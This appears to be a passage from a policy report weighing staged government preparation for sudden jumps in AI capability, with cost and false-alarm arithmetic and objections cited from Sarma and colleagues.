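Whenever the trend continues, staging costs more than the central plan, by 2 units per period in the example. A successful response to a jump saves 11 units, so ten periods of the trend continuing would cost more than one such response would save. The 6% threshold for the chance of a jump also depends on the 30% chance of a slowdown, in which staging saves money. With no chance of a slowdown, the threshold would be about 15%.

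Other drawbacks are hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot, barriers to open-source development, and restrictions on AI tools that defenders need. Officials may give these drawbacks too little weight, because a disaster is obvious while nobody can count the research that people never attempt. Worst-case arguments can also justify almost any precaution, because there is always some small chance of a catastrophe.

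More monitoring brings more false alarms. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Waiting for two indicators to go off reduces this to about 9% but delays the response to a real jump. False alarms also weaken the case for staging. If there were a 20% chance of one whenever no jump occurred, and each added a loss of 5 units, staging would have the lowest expected loss only when the chance of a jump was between about 13% and 49%. A change like OpenAI's new tokenizer could cause a false alarm, and after a few of them officials might ignore a real alarm.

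Preparing for a jump could even make one more likely. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed up its development. A government that publicly prepares for a breakthrough is making such a forecast.

When companies expect rules to keep changing, they have reason to delay complying, and each review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. The EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone its duties for high-risk systems favoured companies that had waited over those that had paid to prepare. A law can reduce this uncertainty by keeping constant the parts that don't depend on AI methods, such as who must report and how quickly, and letting officials change the technical thresholds only on set dates. Companies would then know when a threshold might change, though AI methods could still shift suddenly between reviews.

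Most of these objections apply more strongly to expensive first stages than to cheap ones. Sarma and colleagues favour technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, capability tracking and international forums, all of which would stay useful if AI development shifted to a new method. They concede that if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders expect, many of these preparations will not be ready in time. They advise governments to begin immediately with whatever they can finish quickly.
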